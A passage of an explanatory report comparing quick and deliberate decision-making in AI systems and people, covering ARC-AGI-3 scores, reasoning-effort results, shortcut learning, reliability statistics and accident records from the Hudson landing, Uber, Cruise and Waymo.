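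With the quick planner in reserve, the system accepted about 41% of the paths, yet the combination was slower. One reason is that the network mostly solved open layouts, which the quick planner would also have finished quickly, whereas the formula assumes the network's successes are a random selection. With the thorough planner, the average time fell by more than half on layouts with a few large obstacles but rose slightly on long slalom courses. The accepted paths also tended to be longer or closer to obstacles.

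Yan and colleagues gave the thorough planner the network's rejected path as a starting point. This saved no time overall and sometimes led the planner into the same dead end, an effect that resembles anchoring in people.

Training on the quick planner's solutions raised the network's success rate on separate test layouts from 36% to 50%. Training on the thorough planner's solutions raised it only from 26% to 30%, and on layouts with a series of walls the rate fell from 13% to 4%. The thorough planner's routes depend on looking far ahead, which a network that reacts to nearby obstacles can't easily imitate. Some slow reasoning may therefore be impossible to turn into a quick response.

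### What each route leaves unmet

| Route | Answers in time | Needs little data from the situation | Handles new cases | Detects its own unreliable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed reflexes | Yes, in milliseconds | Yes | New objects, if the danger looks as the designer expected | No |
| Meta-learning | Only if there is time for several attempts | A few attempts or examples | New tasks like those it practised | Little evidence |
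| Two-rate robots | Yes for movements, less so for understanding | Yes, after heavy training | Many new objects and homes | Little evidence |
| System One models | Yes, in under half a second | Yes | Unevenly | Partly, but often not when information is missing |
| Fast and slow solvers combined | Depends on the slow solver | No in SOFAI's grids | Untested outside familiar types of problem | Yes, where it can check the answer |

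The path planner comes closest to meeting the last requirement, but its check depends on an accurate map of the obstacles and an accurate model of how the robot moves. If an obstacle is missing from the map, a dangerous path can pass the check.

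## Controlled tests of AI models on unfamiliar problems

Engineers can test a path planner on something new by leaving an obstacle off its map, because they know exactly what the map contains. Finding problems that are new to language models is harder, because these models learn from a large share of the internet.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes puzzle tests for AI, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) signs that one model had already seen puzzles of the kind it was being tested on. In the foundation's older puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, which a model receives as arrays of numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours the puzzles use, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The foundation concludes that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training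 data. Keeping the test puzzles secret only partly solves this problem, because a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions.

The number of tries also matters. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has an 80% chance of solving it at least once in four tries, but only a 1% chance of solving it all four times. Testers also have to limit, or at least report, how long the model reasons. A model that writes several pages of working before it answers is using a slow process, and its score doesn't show how well it would do in the second or two that the gantry drivers had.

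### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without stated rules. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo key and clicks on cells. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to find out what the controls do, which object it is moving and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

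The designers allowed only very basic assumptions, such as that objects persist, things fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The resulting games resemble the versions of Dubey's video game without familiar meanings. To check that a new game differed from the others, the designers tested whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar. The foundation published 25 games and kept two sets of 55 private. The private games are harder, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public ones.

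The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If people need h actions on a level and the model needs a, the level score is

(h / a)², with h / a capped at 1.15.

A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1% for that level, and one that takes 20 gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

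Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. For each level, the foundation set the human baseline, h, to the middle action count among those who finished it, leaving out everyone who failed. It accepted a game only if at least two people completed every level. The claim that people can solve every game therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

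At launch in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the worst scored 0.1%. A player who completed only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would score almost 7%. The models therefore either failed the first level or needed several times as many actions as people.

Scores then rose very quickly, partly because the models could retain more information. In the foundation's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's models can also run in an adapted setup that keeps their hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both features on.

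In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) emphasizes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it needed the adapted setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A score of 70% could mean that a model finished every level with about 20% more actions than people, or that it matched people on most levels and failed the last ones.

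The standard setup treats every company's model alike, while the adapted one is closer to the way people played, since they could remember their earlier moves without writing anything down. Both setups use private games, so a model is unlikely to have seen the same game before. A developer could still have trained its model on many similar games, which the foundation regards as a form of overfitting. Outsiders can't rule this out, but a rise from 0.5% to 79% on the standard setup in eight months is too large to dismiss.

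### Quick intuition or long reasoning

ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule counts only actions in the game. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), internal computation does not affect the score. Players can also take as long as they like between actions. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how much experience a model needs, but not how fast it responds.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail about GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor. The testers ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much hidden reasoning a model does before it replies:

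| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost in thousands of dollars, standard setup | Cost in thousands of dollars, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

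The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that GPT-6 Astra, with reasoning effort set to "none" on the adapted setup, beat its best standard score by 34 points. One might conclude that the model plays by intuition and only needs a good memory.

It is doubtful that GPT-6 Astra was answering quickly with the effort set to "none", because that setting cost the most to run on both setups. Some of the expense may come from extra turns, since the model has to process the history of the game again each turn. But the setting doesn't stop a model from reasoning in its visible replies, and ARC Prize did not report how much the model wrote at each effort level. Visible reasoning might also explain why "none" beat "low" on the standard setup. There the model loses its hidden reasoning after each turn but can keep its written notes, so it may have done better when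 it had to reason in its replies.

ARC Prize's testers found these notes unusually precise. In one game with parts that change length, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact code to record the positions of the controls, the length of each part and the changes to make, in order. It gathered evidence over many turns, wrote down rules and planned from them, which is slow at any effort setting.

On the adapted setup with maximum effort, however, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. On these games, then, a machine has matched people at learning from little data. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, if it covered all 55 games in the private set that the foundation uses for commercial models. The human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

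ARC Prize reports only the model's relative speed, with runs about 3.7 times faster on the adapted setup than on the standard one. A competition entry with a fixed time limit gives a better idea of absolute speed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that scored 75.56% in nine hours on a single graphics processor. The system tries a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis about the rules, then records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. If those nine hours covered 55 games, it averaged just under ten minutes of machine time per game, not far from the time people took. However, Frieder designed the system for this test, so its score also reflects his understanding of such games.

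### What models can do without written reasoning

A language model runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many sequential reasoning steps it can take before that token appears. Writing down an intermediate result removes the limit, because the next pass can start from it. For example, naming the chemical element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died requires finding the age, 86, and then the element, radon. A model that has to answer with a single word must do both steps inside the network.

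In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve when they had to answer immediately. He fitted a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

share correct = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person would need for the problem and b sets how steeply success falls. H is the model's "time horizon", the length of problem it gets right half the time. With b = 1, a model would solve a third of the problems that take a person twice as long as H. For Claude Opus 4.5, H was about 3.5 minutes, and the best models' horizon had been doubling about every nine months. At that pace it would now be about nine minutes, but this is only an extrapolation.

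The human solution times are the weak point, because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical entrant in an American school mathematics contest would need. The result is good evidence that a quick response can involve a lot of computation, but the problems were of a familiar kind, so it doesn't show that the computation works on unfamiliar ones.

For easy questions, one can compare the same model with and without hidden reasoning. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, made such comparisons on 544 questions that most people can answer. The questions come in families of four similar ones, such as four pictures with objects to count. Besides accuracy on a single try, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 right answers in all:

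| Model | Hidden reasoning (average tokens) | Right on a single try | All 16 right: maths and symbols | All 16 right: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 55.0% | 2.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3,473 | 83.8% | 69.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 88.7% | 47.8% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,838 | 94.1% | 87.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 | 94.9% | 57.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 204 | 97.8% | 98.3% | 90.2% |

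Gemini 4 Argon did better without hidden reasoning than the earlier Gemini 3.6 Flash did with thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning. Newer models therefore seem to give much better first responses, at least on easy questions. Reasoning still helped a great deal with maths and symbols, where one mistake makes the answer wrong, but it made no difference to Gemini 4 Argon's performance on vision.

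These figures probably overstate how well the models do when responding quickly, because the models could show their working in their visible replies. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step in its reply and then gave a different final answer. Greenblatt's test, which required an immediate answer, comes closer to measuring a fast process.

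### Shortcut learning

A model can also answer well for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. Suppose a network learns to tell water birds from land birds using equal numbers of photographs of each. In 95% of the photographs, the background matches the bird's type, water or land. The network can identify the type correctly from the bird's shape 90% of the time. If the two cues are independent given the type of bird, the best weights are ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 for the background and ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 for the shape.

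Given a photograph of a duck on a lawn, the network adds 2.20 points for "water bird" because of the shape and subtracts 2.94 because of the background, leaving −0.74. It therefore classifies the duck as a "land bird" with a probability of 68%. This is sensible given its training, because 68% of the training photographs with that combination of cues showed land birds. Whenever the cues disagree, the network follows the background, as take-the-best would.

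The network is right 95% of the time on photographs like those it learned from. In a city park, where ducks are as likely to be on grass as on water, it is right only half the time, while someone who looked only at the shape would be right 90% of the time. The network's designers could not have predicted this from the original test score. People make the same kind of mistake when they misjudge distances in fog.

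Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularized the name "shortcut learning" for this problem in 2020. That year Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published experiments on a real data set much like this one, which they made by pasting pictures of birds onto backgrounds. A standard network classified about 97% of the test pictures correctly on average, but only about 60% for the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

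To find a shortcut, researchers have to separate cues that normally occur together. Yilmaz and Meister did this with their discs, and researchers can do it with a written problem by changing the detail that the usual answer depends on.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The quick answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five. If the puzzle is changed so that the bat simply costs a dollar, ten cents is correct. A model trained on hundreds of copies of the original puzzle might still answer five cents.

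People form such habits too. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. One problem gave them jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and asked for 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems with the same solution, Luchins gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 and asked for 25. The practised method gives 42, while the correct solution is 28 − 3. Many people missed it, but most people without the practice found it easily. Psychologists call this fixation on a familiar method the Einstellung effect.

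In 2025, Jonathan Kim and colleagues published 100 clinical questions based on the effect. Each question seems to call for a standard medical response but includes a detail that makes that response wrong, for instance because the usual test would be impossible or pointless for that patient. The questions were hard for physicians, who answered 66% correctly on average. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, did worse, though many scored highly on ordinary medical exams.

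Suhana Bedi and colleagues, also in 2025, made a simpler change to multiple-choice questions from a medical exam. They replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", then had a clinician check that the question still made sense, which left 68 questions. A model that knows why the original answer was right should see that it is missing and choose "none". The models' accuracy fell as follows:

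| Model | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 |

The two models with the smallest falls, DeepSeek-R1 (just six questions) and o3-mini, are the ones whose developers had trained them to reason at length before answering. This suggests that the others relied more on matching a question to a familiar answer. But the change also makes the question harder for someone who takes no shortcuts, because choosing "none" requires rejecting every other option, while choosing a diagnosis only requires recognising it. Without a group of doctors answering both versions, one can't tell how much of the fall comes from shortcuts.

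Newer models have replaced all of these. A good score from a current model on the same questions would be hard to interpret, because the questions have been public for more than a year and the altered versions may now be familiar too.

The best recent evidence comes from Kelly and colleagues, who tested 18 models in the autumn of 2026 on questions they had written that year. In about 8% of the wrong answers, and less than 1% of all answers, the model solved a well-known version of the problem instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. Current models still make this mistake, but it is no longer their main weakness on simple questions. However, most of the questions weren't designed to provoke it, and the results don't show how often it happens with difficult clinical cases.

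### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google wanted to know how poorly a model can perform on easy tasks. They wrote questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel got it wrong at least once and at least three out of four people got the original version right. People typically needed about a minute per question.

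The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to get all 16 answers in a family right, their average fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%, although it beat Astra on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model that is good at working out an unfamiliar game isn't necessarily reliable on elementary questions.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because the best ones solved every family at least once. This standard is easy to meet, since one success in 16 tries is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest instead that it consistently gets about 11 of the 544 questions wrong and the others right almost every time. It gave 16 right answers in a row 92% of the time, but would have done so only 70% of the time if its errors were spread evenly over all questions and tries.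 Allowing four tries at a question raised its chance of at least one right answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Weaker models were more erratic. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they always got wrong and half from questions they sometimes got right.

People didn't take the consistency test. On single tries, without a calculator or other tools, they got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did. The test is therefore poor evidence that people are more reliable than AI models overall.

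People and models found different things hard. Among the candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on maths and language, while the models did best on maths and worst on vision. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction (31%) or miscounting objects (23%). Many were near misses, such as a count off by one. More reasoning rarely fixed these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its chance of getting all 16 answers right rose from 55% to 98% on maths and symbols but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

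AI models also fail some visual judgements that people make without noticing. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from the AI company Elorian, describes a test in which models see a picture of horses pulling ploughs and must say whether the chains are carrying the load. The chains are visibly taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered that they hung slack, on all three attempts. The same models said there was no room for two more books on a shelf that had gaps. Elorian presumably chose striking examples, so they don't show how common such errors are. But a driver reacting to a falling gantry relies largely on this kind of immediate grasp of a scene.

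### Rare cases with high stakes

A model with a perfect test score can still fail often enough to matter a great deal in practice. If a model fails in a share r of cases, the probability that it completes n independent cases without failing is (1 − r)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a rough upper limit on the failure rate after n successes and no failures. A model that solves all 55 private games could still fail at about one in twenty new games of the same kind.

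Repeating questions provides less evidence of reliability than the number of answers suggests. Kelly and colleagues collected 3,264 answers from each model. If those answers were independent, a model that made no errors would have a 95% upper limit on its error rate of about 0.1% (3/3,264, by the rule of three). But the answers come from only 136 families of questions, and a model with a blind spot will get the same question wrong repeatedly. Counting families instead raises the limit to about 2%. Models from different companies also fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, so a second model would often have repeated the first one's mistake.

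The limit of 3/n applies only if future cases resemble the test cases, and rare emergencies are the most likely to differ. Models may fail more often on Humanity's First Exam than in everyday use, since it was built from questions that models had got wrong. Benchmark scores also count all errors equally, whatever their consequences, so miscounting mugs lowers the score as much as missing a pedestrian would. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases, testers would need to run it without failure on about three million independent cases drawn from the conditions in which people will use it.

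## What accident and incident records show

Investigators report on some of the emergencies that airlines, robotaxi companies and hospitals face. These records are useful because testers can't stage millions of realistic emergencies. The most thorough reports come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators can often establish what a crew said or a car's computer recorded, and when, to a fraction of a second. But a single accident isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, and the only way to rerun it with a different decision is in simulation.

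### The landing on the Hudson

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above the ground, shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost nearly all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The times below come from the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010):

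| Seconds after the strike | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| 3 | Sullenberger notices that both engines are losing power |
| 10 | He starts the auxiliary power unit, a small generator |
| 12 | He takes over the controls from the first officer |
| 17 | He asks for the checklist for losing both engines |
| 22 | He radios that they are turning back to LaGuardia |
| 60 | He turns down a LaGuardia runway and mentions the Hudson |
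| 95 | He asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey |
| 137 | He tells the controller they will land in the river |
| 212 | Touchdown |

Sullenberger took more than two minutes to decide to land on the Hudson, although the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dramatic details of splash landing* (2009) described a "split-second decision". He first planned to return to LaGuardia, gave that up within about 40 seconds, and considered Teterboro for another minute or so.

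He had 19,663 hours of flying experience, but the airline's training had not covered this situation. Its simulator exercise for losing both engines began at 25,000 feet and always ended with one engine restarting, and pilots never practised landing on water in the simulator. Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet because its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude. In machine learning terms, the checklist suited most of the training distribution, but the accident fell outside it.

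The checklist called for 300 knots to restart the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 after the strike. The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines too damaged to recover. The crew got through about a third of the three-page checklist and never reached the instructions for landing on water.

Starting the auxiliary power unit was probably Sullenberger's best quick response. The crew never reached that step in the checklist, so the unit would have stayed off if he had followed the steps in order. The unit maintained electrical power, which kept the automatic protection against stalling working.

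The aircraft could have glided about 7 miles from where the birds struck, based on the checklist's figure of about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height. One LaGuardia runway began only 4.5 miles away, but the aircraft was flying away from it. Teterboro was 9.5 miles away. Investigators had pilots try to reach both airports in a simulator, and eight of the 15 usable attempts succeeded, including one of the two at Teterboro. These pilots knew what was coming and turned immediately. In the only attempt with a realistic delay, of 35 seconds, the pilot failed to reach the runway.

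One run is little evidence about the effect of delay. The seven failures among pilots who turned immediately better support Sullenberger's decision, because a plane that fell short of the runway could have crashed among New York's buildings. He told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice". Landing on the river was also risky. In 12 usable simulated water landings, only one pilot, an Airbus test pilot, came down as gently as was assumed in the aircraft's certification.

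In *Embodied Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (2021) argues that a version of the gaze heuristic guided the decision. If the point a pilot is gliding towards rises in the windscreen, the aircraft will come down short of it. His evidence is a later remark by Skiles, who said the judgement was "not so much a mathematical calculation as visual" and described how such points move in the windscreen. In the version Farnam Street quotes from one of Gigerenzer's books, the pilot watches the airport's tower.

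This evidence is thin. The NTSB lists the reasons for the decision as the aircraft's position, height, speed and heading, the time already lost, and the populated area around it. It does not list the movement of a point in the windscreen. The rule also applies only to a place the aircraft is flying towards, and LaGuardia was behind the aircraft. Skiles was busy with the checklist while Sullenberger flew and chose where to land. Experienced pilots very likely judge a glide by eye, and these two may have done so, but the record falls well short of showing that the rule determined the decision.

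### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
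|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

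The software predicted an object's movement from its class and recent positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The system therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along the road.

The software might have done better with a cruder rule that anything moving towards the car's lane will probably keep moving, whether it is a person, a bicycle or something unknown. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

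At 1.2 seconds the old software detected an emergency and, as designed, did not brake for the next second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the employee time to take over, but no alarm sounded to alert her until the delay ended.

That second was very important. The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second, and police found that it could slow down by about 9 metres per second every second on that road. Its stopping distance was therefore

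v² / (2a) = 19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres.

Judging by the recorded speeds, the woman was about 22 metres away. With full braking, the car might still have hit her, because brakes take a moment to reach full force, but at a low speed instead of 39 miles an hour. However, Uber's software limited how hard and how abruptly the car could brake, and within those limits immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles an hour. If those limits made a collision unavoidable, the software would slow the car only gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

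Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking system. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the radars of Volvo's and Uber's systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

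The situation was new to the software but not to Uber. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its employees reported occasionally seeing people cross between junctions and were trained to expect it. The employee in the car was there as a slower check on the software. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding, but this employee had spent a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact.

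The NTSB also blamed Uber, which had stopped putting a second employee in each car about five months before the crash and rarely reviewed videos of its drivers. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it improves. In March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. So a person in the driver's seat can't be considered a dependable check without evidence that they are paying attention.

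### The Cruise crash

In the Cruise crash, there was plenty of time for a slower check. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fortune (2024) reported that the robotaxi ran over her and stopped. But its software classified the event as a side-impact collision and made the car pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

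Pulling over was much worse than staying put in this case, although it is usually sensible after a minor collision because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* gives the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb but had calculated its position incorrectly. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

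The designers had presumably prepared for few or no situations in which a person was lying under the car, so the software matched the event to a familiar kind of collision. Such misclassifications are hard to rule out, but the car had already stopped and didn't need to act on this one within seconds. Someone looking at the camera images before it moved again could probably have seen the woman. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have done better, according to Fox Business. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision.

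Cruise hired the investigators who produced these findings, Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators. California had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because, according to the state, the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Smith (2024), a law professor, observed that General Motors was also a client of Quinn Emanuel, and that the firm's report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. The technical findings are easier to believe because they embarrass Cruise.

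### Waymo's school buses and dark traffic lights

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arms out. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 cases that school year in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). By January, the Austin school district had counted about two dozen cases. None ended in a collision, and Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

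School buses are common, so this failure occurred in an ordinary situation, though one that needs a special response. It was also hard to correct. School Bus Fleet quotes a letter in which the district counted five violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one Austin incident, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

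On 12 January 2026, after the recall, another Waymo car approached a bus loading passengers in Austin. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the bus was flashing its red lights and had both stop arms out. This time the car sent a query to a remote employee in Michigan. According to the NTSB, the employee answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The car had time for this slower check, but the person gave the wrong answer. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including the car behind the Waymo.

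Talk1370 reported that the NTSB added a 25 March case to its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, until 2027 or early 2028. The cause remains unsettled until then. Waymo acknowledged a defect by issuing the recall, but the recall doesn't prove that the remedy works, and the January and March cases suggest that the remedy was incomplete.

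Remote help failed in a different way in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a confirmation request to a remote employee before going on. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many sent requests at once that some waited a long time for an answer. Cars stood in the road, traffic built up around them, and Waymo suspended the service.

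A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes. The system had encountered single dark traffic lights before, but not hundreds at once. Stopping to ask is also much safer when one car does it than when a whole fleet does, because the stopped cars can block a city's streets. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

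Waymo's quick response seems to have worked well in January 2026, when one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports that the NTSB's preliminary findings were that the car detected the child and braked heavily before impact, and that there was no evidence of speeding. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and the car slowed from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. No remote employee could have answered in time. The NTSB is still examining whether such a car should anticipate children near a school and slow down earlier.

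### Crash rates per mile

Individual cases can't show whether robotaxis are safer than people overall. For that, researchers compare crashes per mile:

reduction = 1 − (robotaxi crashes / robotaxi miles) / (human crashes / human miles).

The difficulty in comparing robotaxis with human drivers is choosing which human miles to count. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo built a human benchmark from police records and traffic estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. They left out motorways and adjusted the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where the robotaxis drove most. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the benchmark, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo later reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million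 miles up to September 2025.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver in those places. The researchers work for Waymo, but the differences are too large for modest errors in the benchmark to explain. The average driver is a fairly low standard, since the human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The comparison also counts every crash a car was involved in, whoever caused it. The results apply only to Waymo's system, including its remote staff.

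Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. About 1.26 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so average driving would lead to about two deaths over 170 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average would still have a 12% chance of driving that far without a death.

The comparison also leaves out failures that don't end in a crash, such as the school bus violations in Austin or a robotaxi stuck at a dark junction. Robotaxis can have a good average and still fail in strange ways. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over a certain distance and robotaxis injure 20, five of them in ways that any attentive driver would have avoided. Replacing the drivers would mean 80 fewer people injured, but the average would be a poor guide to injuries if the situation behind those five became more common, as dark traffic lights did in San Francisco.

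### A sepsis alarm in the pandemic

Hospitals had a similar experience with alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, sold a model that continually scored patients' risk of sepsis from data such as temperature, pulse and lab results. It had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, before covid-19 existed. In the spring of 2020, hospitals filled with covid-19 patients. Many had fevers and rapid breathing, which in earlier patients had often pointed to a bacterial infection.

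Andrew Wong and colleagues counted sepsis alerts in 24 American hospitals around the time of their first covid cases. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled (1.43 / 0.65 = 2.2). The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020 because so many seemed spurious. The count doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong, since severe covid can lead to sepsis.

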